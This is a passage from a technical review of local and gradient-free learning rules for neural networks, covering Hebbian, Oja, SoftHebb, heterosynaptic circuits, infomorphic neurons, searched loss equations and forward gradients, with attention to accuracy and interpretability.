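where η is the step size. Hebb's rule diverges because it feeds on itself. Larger weights produce a larger output, which produces larger weight changes. A constant decay of the weights does not solve this. As Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025), in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, note, the weights then either shrink to zero or still grow without limit.

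Erkki Oja's 1982 rule modifies the Hebbian update by subtracting a term that grows with the square of the output. This lengthens the weight vector when its length is below 1 and shortens it when its length is above 1. The table shows both rules for a neuron with two inputs, which each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Each update uses the average over many examples and a step size of 0.1.

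| Updates | Weights under Hebb's rule | Weights under Oja's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.00) | (0.50, 0.00) |
| 10 | (1.61, 1.00) | (0.79, 0.52) |
| 50 | (982, 981) | (0.71, 0.71) |

Both rules find the direction in which the two inputs rise and fall together, but only Oja's settles there. In general, the weights of a single Oja neuron converge to a vector of length 1 along the first principal component, the direction in which its inputs vary most. The vector's sign depends on the starting weights. We can therefore say exactly what the neuron computes, although only in terms of the statistics of its inputs. For small patches of photographs, the first principal component is roughly overall brightness.

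In a layer of many neurons, Oja's rule also needs some mechanism to make the neurons differ. If they all receive the same inputs and learn independently, they all converge to the same component.

### Competition between neurons

In a winner-take-all layer, only the most active neuron learns from each input, so different neurons come to specialise in different inputs. Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield developed an influential version in *Unsupervised learning by competing hidden units* (2019). It strengthens the winner's response to the input and applies an anti-Hebbian change that weakens the response of the k-th most active neuron, for a chosen k. This pushes the neurons' weights further apart and lets them learn more complex features.

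Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, replaced the single winner with a graded competition. Their method, SoftHebb, builds on a 2021 theory by Moraitis and colleagues. If u_k is the total weighted input to neuron k, the layer computes

- y_k = exp(u_k/τ) / Σ_l exp(u_l/τ)
- Δw_ik = η y_k (x_i − u_k w_ik)

The first line is the softmax function, which turns the neurons' total inputs into shares that add up to 1. The temperature τ sets how even the shares are. In the multilayer version, the most active neuron applies the weight update in the second line, and all the others apply it with the sign reversed. For example, if three neurons have total inputs of 2, 1 and 0 and τ is 1, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first neuron's weights move towards the input at a rate of 0.67, and the weights of the other two move away from it at rates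 of 0.24 and 0.09.

In the theory, each competing neuron stands for one possible hidden cause of the input, and its share is the probability that this cause produced the input. Learning fits this model to the data.

### Accuracy from MNIST to ImageNet

SoftHebb did not work well at first in networks with more than one layer. A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden neurons reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST but only 43.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.7% for backpropagation. Adding a second Hebbian layer lowered the CIFAR-10 result to 32.9%. Earlier competitive methods had the same problem. In a single convolutional layer, Journé and colleagues found that hard winner-take-all learning reached 62.7% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the 63.9% from random weights. In the same layer, SoftHebb reached 71.1% and backpropagation 72.4%.

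Journé and colleagues made depth useful by combining soft competition and the anti-Hebbian term with an architecture in which each layer halves the resolution of the image and has four times as many neurons as the one before. They trained each layer with a single pass through the images, then froze it before training the next. Only the final linear classifier used labels.

| Data | Hidden layers | SoftHebb | Same network, backpropagation |
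|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 99.35% | 99.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 80.31% | 83.97% |
| STL-10 | 4 | 76.23% | 74.51% |
| ImageNette (a small subset of ImageNet) | not given | 80.98% | 85.30% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 27.3% | not run |

The gaps on small images are modest, and SoftHebb outperforms backpropagation on STL-10. But the backpropagation network learned only from STL-10's 5,000 labelled training images, while SoftHebb's hidden layers need no labels. Backpropagation does much better when it trains a larger network without labels. Journé and colleagues cite 91.5% for one such method, SimCLR.

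SoftHebb's accuracy on ImageNet in 2022 was 27.3%, far too low for practical use. This was about twice the 14.0% that the same architecture reached with random weights, and well above the results the SoftHebb paper cites for feedback alignment. It was far below the 66% that Kerjan and colleagues later reached with equilibrium propagation, which uses an error signal.

### Weights as prototypes

The first layer of a competitive network is unusually easy to interpret. In SoftHebb without the anti-Hebbian term, a neuron's weights stop changing when the x_i and u_k w_ik terms balance on average. The weight vector then points in the direction of the average input, weighted by the neuron's share of each input. A first-layer neuron has one weight per input pixel, so we can display its weights as a picture, which is a prototype of the inputs the neuron wins. In a fully connected layer trained on digits,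 a neuron that wins mostly sevens would look like a blurred seven. In a convolutional layer, the picture shows a small patch.

If one neuron wins the competition to respond to two unrelated patterns equally often, the prototype stored in its weights becomes a blend of both, and the neuron is polysemantic. This is likely whenever the data contain more distinct patterns than the layer has neurons.

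The anti-Hebbian term makes the weights even harder to interpret, because they also reflect inputs for which the neuron lost the competition. Journé and colleagues report that without the term, the first layer learns simple edge-like filters, all with a length of 1. With it, some neurons settle at other lengths and learn less standard features. Accuracy was highest at a temperature of about 1, where both kinds coexist, so the most accurate version does not have the weights that are easiest to describe.

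In deeper layers, the weights no longer correspond to pixels. On STL-10, a fourth-layer neuron takes input from 1,536 third-layer channels, each produced by several rounds of filtering and pooling. Its weights may still be an average of the inputs it wins, but those inputs are lists of activities that we cannot look at directly. The probabilistic interpretation is also weaker, because the network uses the softmax shares for learning but passes a different function of the activity to the next layer.

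To examine these deeper layers, Journé and colleagues found the image patches that most excited five randomly chosen neurons in each layer, and searched numerically for inputs that would excite a neuron most. First-layer neurons responded to small, simple patches regardless of the object, while fourth-layer neurons responded to larger patches showing specific types of object. Choosing neurons at random makes this evidence more convincing than selecting the best examples, but five neurons out of 6,144 are too few to show how many have a single meaning. Backpropagation produces a similar progression, so a fairer test would change only the learning rule, as a recent experiment with constrained Hebbian learning does.

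### What a layer cannot learn without targets

Baldi and Sadowski argue that a deep network trained by stacking local learning rules may learn interesting representations but cannot learn complex functions from input to output, even if the top layer has access to the correct answers. They conclude that no form of Hebbian learning can find optimal weights for a feedforward network. Finding them requires information about the targets to travel backward to the deep layers, through what they call a learning channel.

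Suppose a network has two independent inputs, one that is always 3 or −3 and one that is always 1 or −1, and a single linear hidden neuron that follows Oja's rule. The first input varies more, so the hidden weights converge to (1, 0) whatever the task is. This makes the neuron perfectly interpretable, since it simply passes on the first input. The output layer can reproduce the target perfectly if the target is the first input, but if it is the second, the neuron carries no information about it and no output weight can help. In that case, backpropagation would move the hidden weights to (0, 1) and bring the error to zero.

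How much this matters in practice depends on three assumptions.

The example has only one hidden neuron, so it has to discard some information. With two neurons competing, the layer could keep both inputs, and the output layer could select between them. SoftHebb relies on width in a similar way. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving with depth only when each new layer was sufficiently wider than the last.

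In the example, the target is also unrelated to the strongest pattern in the data. This is less of a problem with photographs, because objects of the same class tend to look alike, so a layer that groups similar images will often separate the classes as well. The groups still don't match the classes perfectly. When Journé and colleagues fine-tuned their STL-10 network with backpropagation, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.5%. This fits Baldi and Sadowski's claim that purely local learning stops short of the optimum, but suggests that the shortfall can be small.

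The limit depends on what counts as local. Baldi and Sadowski note that backpropagation may qualify as Hebbian if we treat the backpropagated error as a local variable. The argument also doesn't apply to layers that train directly on labels, since they receive the targets.

Li and Choa (2026), in *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics*, show how a target changes what a Hebbian rule can do. Their update adds a Hebbian term, an Oja-style term and, when a target t is available, (t − y)x. The network has four 10 × 10 weight matrices, two for the forward path and two for feedback, and learns two associations, A and B. When they trained it on A and then on B, the average weights into A's two output units fell by 1.27 and 1.05 times the amount they had changed while the network learned A. The feedback weights kept a trace of A. An observer can follow the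 whole process because the network has only 400 weights and each input and output unit has a known meaning, but neither property comes from the learning rule.

### Local plasticity that computes gradients

Ziyin and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Baldi and Sadowski. They argue that simple local rules can come to compute gradients in almost any circuit. Their rules are heterosynaptic, meaning that the change at one connection depends on a signal that reaches the neuron through another. Suppose a group of neurons responds to its ordinary inputs h with p = Wh, and later receives a second signal q = Vk from other neurons with activity k. The two sets of weights change by

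- ΔW = η q hᵀ − γW
- ΔV = η p kᵀ − γV

where γ is a decay rate. Backpropagation fits this pattern, with the backpropagated error as the second signal. Unlike Hebb's rule, the update to W does not multiply the input by the response that W itself produced, so it avoids the runaway growth.

The second signal is linked to the gradient when V stops changing, which for a single input means that γV = η p kᵀ. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to p, the second signal is then q = φ VVᵀ g, where φ = γ/(η p·g). The matrix VVᵀ can stretch or shrink the gradient in different directions but cannot reverse it, so the neurons descend the loss if φ is negative and climb it if φ is positive. In networks of ReLU neurons, p·g is the same at every layer, so the layers either all descend or all climb.

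This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. In the single-input case, q always points along p, the neurons' own response, so a step almost at right angles to the true gradient can still count as following it. Over many inputs, V settles to an average and can transmit more of the gradient. The simulations show increasing alignment. In one, Ziyin and colleagues let small circuits evolve by growing and pruning connections. Over 200 generations, the share of heterosynaptic updates rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in circuits of four neurons, and the updates became more aligned with the gradient.

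These circuits are consistent with Baldi and Sadowski because they receive an error. A "root" node gets the difference between the output and the target, and the other neurons pass on signals that depend on that difference, so the circuit builds its own learning channel.

Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) study one such circuit in detail in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, which *PNAS* published in October 2026. In MIT's news article about the paper, *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, Michalowski (2026) emphasises that the network organises itself without a developer's guidance. The 2024 preprint and the 2025 paper do not count as independent evidence, because they share two authors, the 2025 paper uses the preprint's circuit as its standard example, and the journal version of the preprint cites the evolution experiment as companion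 work.

The circuit has a forward stream that turns an image into an answer and a feedback stream that carries the output error back. Random connections link the two streams at each layer. These bridges only deliver teaching signals and do not make neurons fire. If the bridges in both directions learn at the same rate, matching pairs receive identical Hebbian changes while their old values decay, so the difference between them is multiplied by 1 − γ at every step. With γ = 0.01, about 37% of it remains after 100 steps. Huh (2026), in *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a commentary on the paper, points out that the bridge updates are in effect plain Hebbian learning. They build a path for the error rather than extract features from the image.

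Recovering the gradient requires both matching bridges and a feedback stream that matches the forward stream as a whole. Liao and colleagues observe this overall match in successful runs but do not prove it. In one run with four hidden layers, which they chose to illustrate the problem, training diverged even though the bridges stayed aligned. Huh adds that small mismatches compound with depth, and that the feedback does not depend on whether a forward neuron was active for a given image.

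| Data | Self-assembling circuit | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.85% | 98.44% | 97.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.91% | 50.36% | 47.85% |
| STL-10 | 41.50% | 41.00% | 39.29% |

The circuit beat backpropagation on six of seven datasets, but all the networks were weak. SoftHebb's convolutional network scored almost 30 points higher on CIFAR-10. Liao and colleagues searched 64 combinations of learning rates for their method, so a lead of one or two points may partly reflect tuning. But the bridges clearly matter, because when only the forward weights learned, the network did no better on CIFAR-10 than a linear model, at about 40%.

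The success of these circuits is a reason to expect less help with interpretability from local plasticity, because a rule that follows even a stretched gradient may well produce much the same network as backpropagation. Liao and colleagues see early signs of this similarity in their network, where the correlations among weights after training resemble those in networks trained with ordinary gradient descent. They leave a detailed analysis of the representation to future work. They also find that the weights come to use only a few independent directions. Huh warns that such a bottleneck can block learning about features outside those directions.

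## Infomorphic neurons and learning rules that can be read

A Hebbian rule specifies how each weight changes, but finding out what the neuron ends up computing may take further mathematics. Designers of infomorphic neurons instead start by stating what kind of information a neuron's output should carry, then derive the weight changes from that. Perin and colleagues search automatically for a short equation to serve as each layer's loss. Both approaches produce learning goals that a person can read, so they are useful for testing whether such goals make networks easier to interpret.

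### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another. If a neuron fires for half of all images and its input fully determines whether it fires, the input carries 1 bit of information about the output.

When a neuron has two inputs, the total does not show how each contributes. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, splits it into four parts:

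- redundant information, which either input provides on its own
- information unique to the first input
- information unique to the second input
- synergistic information, which only the two inputs together provide

If both inputs are copies of the same fair bit and the neuron passes it on, all the information is redundant. If the inputs are instead independent fair bits and the neuron computes their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, neither input alone gives any information about the output. Together they determine it, so intuitively the whole bit is synergistic.

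Co-information, a quantity from ordinary information theory, can distinguish these two cases. It is the sum of the information each input carries alone, minus the information both carry together. *Partial Information Decomposition*, a page of documentation for the dit software, gives +1 bit for the copied bit and −1 bit for XOR. But co-information equals redundancy minus synergy, so a neuron with equal amounts of both would score zero. Ordinary information theory supplies only three equations for the four parts, so researchers have to define one more quantity, usually redundancy, and they have proposed many competing definitions.

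Infomorphic neurons use the one that Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020) proposed in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*. This measure is smooth, so a neuron can follow its gradient. For inputs s1 and s2 and output t, the redundancy is the average of

log₂ [ p(t | S1 = s1 or S2 = s2) / p(t) ]

The "or" statement contains only what either input could have revealed by itself. Suppose both inputs of the XOR neuron are 1, so its output is 0. If we know only that at least one input is 1, the combinations (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) remain equally likely, and only the last gives an output of 0. The probability of the true output therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which gives log₂(2/3), or about −0.585 bit. The other input combinations give the same value. Each input alone carries 0 bits about the output, so each unique part must be +0.585 bit to offset the −0.585.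 The synergy is then 0.415 bit, which brings the total to 1 bit.

Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral work through the same example and also find negative redundancy, unique parts that cancel it, and a synergy below 1 bit. The table adds a neuron that copies its first input and ignores the second.

| Output | Redundant | Unique to first input | Unique to second input | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
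| Copy of a bit that both inputs carry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR of two independent bits | −0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Copy of the first of two independent bits | 0.415 | 0.585 | −0.415 | 0.415 |

Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral interpret negative values as misinformation. Someone who knew only the "or" statement about the XOR neuron would be more likely to guess its output wrongly. The three also split each part into two non-negative components, one informative and one misinformative. For the XOR redundancy, the informative component is 0.415 bits and the misinformative component is 1 bit.

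This gives the negative numbers a coherent meaning, but the names of the parts become less reliable as descriptions. The first input to the XOR neuron has 0.585 bit of "unique information" about the output, although that input alone reveals nothing about it. The copying neuron has the same amount, so a goal that rewarded only this part would score the two neurons equally. The copying neuron also has 0.415 bit of redundancy with an input it ignores.

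Williams and Beer's original measure gives the intuitive answers in all three cases: one full bit of redundant, synergistic and unique information respectively. However, every definition has a cost. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can have all of these properties:

- No part is ever negative.
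- The redundant information about a pair of outputs equals the redundant information about one of them plus that about the other once the first is known.
- Relabelling the possible values of a signal changes nothing.

Ordinary mutual information has all three properties. The shared-exclusions measure gives up the first, non-negativity, to keep the other two, which are also reasonable. Whether independent inputs can be redundant also depends on the definition. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) includes a proof that they cannot be under some plausible requirements, including non-negative redundancy. Matthias and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which properties are essential. A goal such as "maximise redundancy" is therefore precise only if the definition of redundancy is specified.

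### From a goal to weight changes

An infomorphic neuron with two inputs combines them in two separate weighted sums. One sum, R, carries the signal to process, such as an image. The other, C, carries context that guides learning, such as a label. The neuron then fires at random with a probability that depends on both. Makkeh and colleagues write its goal as

G = Γ₁ × unique(R) + Γ₂ × unique(C) + Γ₃ × redundant + Γ₄ × synergistic + Γ₅ × residual

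where the residual is the randomness in the neuron's output that neither input explains. The designer chooses the five numbers Γ, and the neuron adjusts its weights to increase G. For the weights on the image, the update is the average over a batch of examples of

f(r, c) × (slope of the activation function with respect to r) × (input x)

The factor f describes how G would change if the neuron fired more readily for that combination of r and c. It depends on the chosen Γ and on how often each combination occurs. The neuron estimates these frequencies by sorting r and c into bins and counting.

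The rule uses no error signal from later layers, so it is local in space. It is less clearly local in time, because it needs statistics from many examples. Makkeh and colleagues acknowledge that the equations are too complex and the histogram too memory-intensive to be biologically plausible.

The rule also only approximately follows its stated goal, because the gradient treats the frequency of each combination of r and c as fixed, even though changing the weights changes it. *What should a neuron aim for?* gives no strong prior argument for this shortcut and justifies it by the good results.

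### Digits, bars and memories

Makkeh and colleagues tried two-input neurons on three tasks.

The first was the ten-neuron MNIST network from the first section, with the whole image as R and one element of the label as C. The main goal was redundancy, which had a weight of 1. The unique and synergistic parts had weights of 0.1 to keep neurons from becoming inactive. Average test accuracy over 100 runs was 89.7%, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression, a standard method that fits one weighted sum per class.

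Logistic regression is an unusually good comparison here because, during testing, the label input is zero and each neuron's firing probability has exactly the same formula as in logistic regression. The two methods therefore train the same kind of classifier with different rules. When the researchers displayed the infomorphic neurons' weights as images, they could recognise each neuron's digit, but the weights from logistic regression looked much the same. The information-theoretic goal was not necessary to make the neurons readable, because each one is assigned a digit and connects directly to the pixels.

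The goal did provide useful diagnostics. Neurons for easily confused digits ended with less redundant information and more information unique to the image, which means they still responded to details unrelated to their label.

In another task, eight neurons received 8 × 8 pixel images in which each of eight horizontal bars appeared with probability one half. Each neuron's context was the activity of the other seven, and its goal was to maximise the information unique to the image, which pushed it to encode something the others did not. After training, almost every neuron encoded a different bar. When two neurons occasionally encoded the same bar, both had low unique and high redundant information, so an observer could spot the failure without looking at the weights.

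The average unique information was 0.77 bit, although a neuron that encodes one bar perfectly might be expected to have 1 bit. Makkeh and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to incomplete training and weak interference between neurons. The measure itself may also contribute, since the copying neuron in the table works perfectly but has only 0.585 bit of unique information. For both that neuron and the trained ones, unique and synergistic information together come close to 1 bit.

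This is the best example of a local goal leading to readable neurons without labels, but the task had exactly one neuron for each independent feature. With 24 bars and still eight neurons, each neuron could fire when at least two bars from its own group of three were present. Each would then carry one full bit about the image that no other neuron carried, just as it would if it detected a single bar. The goal would still be easy to state, but the neurons would respond to mixtures of bars.

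The third task was to store patterns and recall them from noisy versions, as a Hopfield network does. Each of 100 neurons received one element of a pattern as R and the activity of the other neurons as C. Trained with redundancy as the main goal, the network stored 35 patterns, compared with 14 for a classical Hopfield network of that size.

Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, later raised this to about 159 patterns per 100 neurons, where the theoretical limit is 200. They also tried two simpler goals. Networks stored about 162 patterns when each neuron maximised the ordinary mutual information between its output and its target, but none when it maximised co-information.

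Blümel and colleagues still regard redundancy as the underlying principle, because the simpler goal of carrying as much information as possible about the target works only while nearly all of the mutual information is redundant. But training this network did not require the decomposition. The simpler goal is at least as easy to understand, and it does not depend on a disputed definition.

### Adding the neighbours as a third input

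Two inputs per neuron are too few for a hidden layer that learns from labels. If every neuron maximises the information its image input shares with the whole label, many will learn the same thing, while neurons trained only to differ from their neighbours may encode details unrelated to the label. *What should a neuron aim for?* therefore gives each hidden neuron three inputs: the image (F, for feedforward), the label (C, for context) and the activity of other neurons in the layer (L, for lateral).

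With three inputs, the decomposition has 18 parts, and the residual brings the number of goal terms to 19. Some parts are easy to describe, such as {F}{C}, the information that both the image and the label provide but the neighbours do not. Others are harder, such as {F}{CL}, the information that the image provides on its own and that the label and neighbours provide only in combination.

Definitions also become more of a problem with three inputs. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) discusses a proof that measures satisfying several standard axioms then break down, because the parts no longer add up to the whole. The shared-exclusions measure avoids this contradiction because it allows negative redundancy, which those axioms rule out.

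The researchers first chose a goal by reasoning and maximised {F}{C} alone. They then searched for better weights for all the terms, keeping each between −1 and 1. They ran six searches of 1,000 trials each, using accuracy on validation images (images held back from training) as the score. Of the six resulting goals, they kept the one that worked best in larger layers. Removing terms one by one showed that four mattered most:

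| Part | Weight | What the weight encourages |
|---|---|---|
| {F}{C} | 0.98 | Encode what the image and label share and the neighbours lack |
| {F}{L} | −0.99 | Avoid what the image and neighbours share but the label lacks |
| {F}{C}{L} | 0.33 | Allow some overlap with neighbours on what is relevant to the label |
| {FC}{FL} | −0.97 | Avoid information that requires combining the image with either the label or the neighbours |

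The tuned goal includes the hand-chosen term and adds others that make sense in hindsight. Three of the four weights are near the limits of the allowed range, so a wider search might have found a different balance.

The next table compares the accuracy of these networks with that of backpropagation networks with the same number of hidden neurons.

| Data and hidden neurons | Goal | Infomorphic network | Backpropagation |
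|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | Hand-chosen | 92.8% | about 95% |
| MNIST, 100 | Tuned on MNIST | 94.9% | about 95% |
| MNIST, 2,000 | Tuned on MNIST | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | Tuned on MNIST | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | Tuned on CIFAR-10 | 42.5% | 42.2% |

When every neuron received input from all its neighbours, accuracy peaked at 500 neurons and then fell, because training no longer converged well. Limiting each neuron to input from 100 neighbours solved this and produced the result for 2,000 neurons. The backpropagation network of that size kept connections between all neighbours, so the two networks in that row are not exactly matched.

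The rules perform almost equally well on CIFAR-10, but only in a network too small to do the task well. In the SoftHebb experiments, a fully connected backpropagation network with 2,000 hidden neurons reached 55.7% accuracy. The small network may hide differences that would appear in a better one.

The evidence on depth is preliminary but encouraging. With the same goal weights, a network with hidden layers of 1,600 and 400 neurons reached 97.7% on MNIST, slightly more than the single layer of 2,000. Two other deep networks, each with 1,000 neurons in total, reached about 97%, the same as a single layer of that size. Every hidden layer in these networks received the label directly. In the single-layer network, replacing the label with feedback from the output layer lowered accuracy with 100 neurons but worked reasonably well in larger layers.

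### Searching for a readable rule

The goals so far came from a fixed list of information terms. Perin and colleagues start from a list of simple algebraic terms instead and let a search decide which ones each layer should use. The search works as follows:

1. For each layer, list the single numbers that result from multiplying up to four nearby inputs, weights and outputs together and summing over all their indices. An example is the squared length of the layer's output.
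2. Give every term a coefficient, and define the layer's loss as the weighted sum of the terms.
3. Train many randomly initialised copies of a small network, with each layer following only its own loss.
4. Measure the global loss at the end, and use backpropagation through the whole training run to improve the coefficients.
5. Repeat with new random networks.

For classification, the search ran for about 4,200 rounds, each training 512 copies of the network, eventually for 500 steps. It based each change to the coefficients on the 64 worst copies, to discourage rules that work only from lucky starting weights. It also represented each coefficient as a product of two learned numbers, which favours rules with few terms. Earlier searches for local rules mostly used a small neural network as the rule, which leaves a second network to interpret.

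The researchers discovered the rule on the digits 0 to 4 and tested it on 5 to 9. Each image was one row of 28 pixels with its sign flipped at random, so no linear method could solve the task. Each layer had access to its own signals and those of the next layer, which gave the last two layers access to the labels. The main question was whether the first layer could learn something useful without them. The table compares the discovered rule with full backpropagation and with networks in which backpropagation trained only the last two layers.

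| First layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained with backpropagation | 71% |
| Fixed at the principal components of the data | 68% |
| Trained with the discovered rule | 67% |
| Fixed at the independent components of the data | 65% |
| Fixed at random weights | 63% |

The rule does clearly better than leaving the first layer untrained, but slightly worse than principal components, which a Hebbian rule could find without any search.

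The discovered equations are short enough to analyse. The two main terms in the last layer's loss are the log-probability of the correct class, which is the usual classification loss with its sign reversed, and that class's score before normalisation. Both have negative coefficients, so training raises them. The search has more or less rediscovered the usual classification loss for this layer.

The first layer is more interesting because it has no access to the labels. With X as the input, W as the weights and Y as the layer's output, the largest terms in its loss are, apart from a common scale,

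16.9 ‖WᵀY‖² − 15.6 (‖Y‖² + Y·WX)

Perin and colleagues describe these as terms that promote large outputs and terms that keep training stable. A little algebra gives a more specific reading. The layer uses ReLU neurons, so Y·WX equals ‖Y‖², and the bracket is 2 Y·WX. Now suppose we try to reconstruct the input from the layer's output with the same weights. The squared error is

‖X − WᵀY‖² = ‖X‖² − 2 Y·WX + ‖WᵀY‖²

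Training cannot change ‖X‖², and the other two terms have almost the same proportions as in the discovered loss. The first layer therefore learns largely to preserve its input, which may be why its accuracy is so close to that of principal components, which give the best linear reconstruction. The discovered loss also has smaller terms that reward activity in the first and second layers, so the match is not exact. The corresponding coefficients in the rule for the reconstruction task, 1.81 and −1.83, match even more closely.

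This is a benefit of readable rules, since nobody could do the same with a rule stored in a neural network. But the equations describe what the first layer as a whole learns to do. They don't determine which pixel patterns a particular neuron will detect, because many sets of features can preserve an input equally well. The published equations also leave out smaller terms for legibility, and Perin and colleagues do not report how well networks train without those terms.

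The method is still at an early stage. The classification rule worked only partly in a network with a first layer twice as wide, and training became less stable. In a self-supervised task on full MNIST images, where each layer had access only to its own signals, the method's final loss was 17.1, compared with 5.5 for backpropagation and 22.5 when the first two layers stayed at random weights.

Giving layers more information did not always help either. Access to the next layer improved classification but not reconstruction, which fits Baldi and Sadowski's argument that deep layers need information about the targets. Access to all later layers made the rules worse, even though it let every layer use the true classification loss. The search evidently failed to find a better rule that was available.

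### Readable goals and hidden neurons

*What should a neuron aim for?* acknowledges that its kind of interpretability "differs from other notions". The approach explains what information processing a type of task requires rather than how a network solves a particular task. Of the three senses of "interpretable" in the first section, this fits the interpretable objective. The paper does not test what individual hidden neurons represent.

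The main goal may discourage neurons that stand for one thing. If the image input and the label input both match a neuron's output exactly, the redundant information equals the output's entropy, which is largest when the neuron fires half the time. A neuron that fires only for threes has an entropy of 0.47 bit, while one that fires for 0, 2, 3, 6 and 8 has 1 bit. There are 126 ways to divide ten digits into two groups of five, and the goal does not favour divisions that a person would recognise. Inputs from neighbouring neurons encourage each neuron to learn a different division, which helps the classifier but does not make the divisions easier to name. The ten-neuron network avoided this problem because its designers had assigned a digit to every neuron.

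Tuning weakens even the claim that the objective is interpretable. Infomorphic neurons learn locally, but finding their goal involved training thousands of networks and selecting for accuracy. The search by Perin and colleagues depends even more directly on a global signal, because it sends the global loss back through hundreds of training steps. In both cases, researchers can reuse the rule without repeating the search. For example, the infomorphic goal tuned on MNIST scored only 1.4 points lower on CIFAR-10 than one tuned for that dataset.

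The hand-chosen goal avoids this problem, and we can justify its single term without referring to accuracy, but it scores about two points lower on MNIST. The tuned goal has a negative weight on {F}{L} because networks with that weight classified more validation images correctly. This is close to how we would explain any hidden neuron trained with backpropagation, by saying that it does whatever lowers the loss, except that the tuned goal is the same for every hidden neuron and fits on one line.

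## Evolution strategies and other perturbation methods

Perturbation methods train a network by trial and error. They make small random changes to its weights or activities, measure how the loss changes, and use the result to update each weight. They apply trial and error to the weights and keep the ordinary global loss, whereas designers of infomorphic neurons used it to tune a goal for each neuron. Most perturbation methods are gradient-estimating rules.

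### How a random change estimates the gradient

In the two-weight chain, the gradient at the starting weights is (−2, −0.5), the slopes for w1 and w2. Suppose we don't know this and raise both weights by 0.01. The loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.4752, so its slope in the direction (1, 1) is about −2.5. Multiplying this slope by the direction gives an estimate of the gradient. We can do the same after raising w1 and lowering w2.

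| Direction | Slope of the loss | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −2.5 | (−2.5, −2.5) |
| (1, −1) | −1.5 | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| Average of the two estimates | | (−2, −0.5) |

One estimate makes the slope for w2 five times as steep as it should be and the other gives it the wrong sign, but their average is exactly right. Each measurement mixes the slopes of all the weights, so the estimate for w2 contains its own slope of −0.5 plus an error from w1, which is −2 in one case and +2 in the other. Such errors cancel over many random directions.

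They cancel slowly in a large network, because every weight adds to the error in every other weight's estimate. Qin and Huang (2026), in *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients*, give the variance of the estimate for weight i, when the directions are random numbers from a normal distribution, as

(‖g‖² + g_i²) / K

where g_i is that weight's slope, ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared slopes of all the weights, and K is the number of directions. If a network has 10 million weights with slopes of similar size, the typical error after one measurement is about 3,000 times the slope itself. It takes about 10 million measurements to make the two equal. Changing each weight separately would give the whole gradient, almost without error, for the same effort.

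In a network of that size, averaging over 64 random directions at right angles to one another typically gives an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.0025, so the two are almost perpendicular. Training can still make progress if the steps are small, because the errors cancel from step to step while the tiny correct part accumulates.

The formula depends on the slopes, though, and only indirectly on the number of weights, so a weight with a slope near zero adds almost no noise. Qin and Huang confirmed this in a small test network, where the noise followed the squared slopes rather than the weight count.

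### Forward gradients

Atılım Güneş Baydin and colleagues proposed forward gradients in 2022. The computer calculates the exact slope of the loss in a random direction during a single forward pass, so it doesn't have to change the weights and compare two losses. It calculates each value together with how fast that value would change if the weights moved in that direction.

For the direction (1, 1) in the chain, the hidden value is 0.5 and rises at a rate of 1. The output is 1 and rises at a rate of 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, since both weights contribute. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is −1, so the loss changes at a rate of −2.5. The network doesn't need to store its activities for a backward pass, but the estimate is as noisy as before because the noise comes from the choice of direction.

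Qin and Huang reduce the noise by calculating the exact gradient for the final layer, which needs only a simple formula, and using forward gradients for the layers before it, called the trunk. They tested this on Wikipedia text with a small language model of 16 million parameters, about 80% of them in the final layer. The table gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

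| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 150 |
| Split method, very small steps in the trunk | 387 |
| Trunk frozen at random weights | 668 |
| Split method, ordinary steps in the trunk | 1,733 |
| Forward gradients for the whole network | 2,885 |

With ordinary steps, training the trunk gave worse results than leaving it random. Qin and Huang attribute this to Adam, a common optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes). Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's usual size, so a weight whose gradient is nearly all noise still takes a full step. Cutting the trunk's steps to 3% of their usual size solved the problem. The badly trained trunk would have been a poor subject for interpretation, like the useless blocks that Hao and colleagues found under feedback alignment.

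The successful version used 35% less memory than backpropagation, but each step took 3.2 times as long. Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues point out in *Memory Savings at What Cost?* that such comparisons usually leave out checkpointing, in which backpropagation stores fewer activities and recomputes the rest when it needs them. In their tests, forward gradients and similar methods saved memory but required more computation and longer training.

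### Evolution strategies and EGGROLL

Weight perturbation changes the weights and measures the resulting loss, so it doesn't need derivatives. Researchers call such methods zeroth-order. Evolution strategies are the best-known version. They create a population of slightly altered copies of a network, score every copy on the task, and combine all the alterations into one update. This differs from evolving networks by having people choose which offspring survive.

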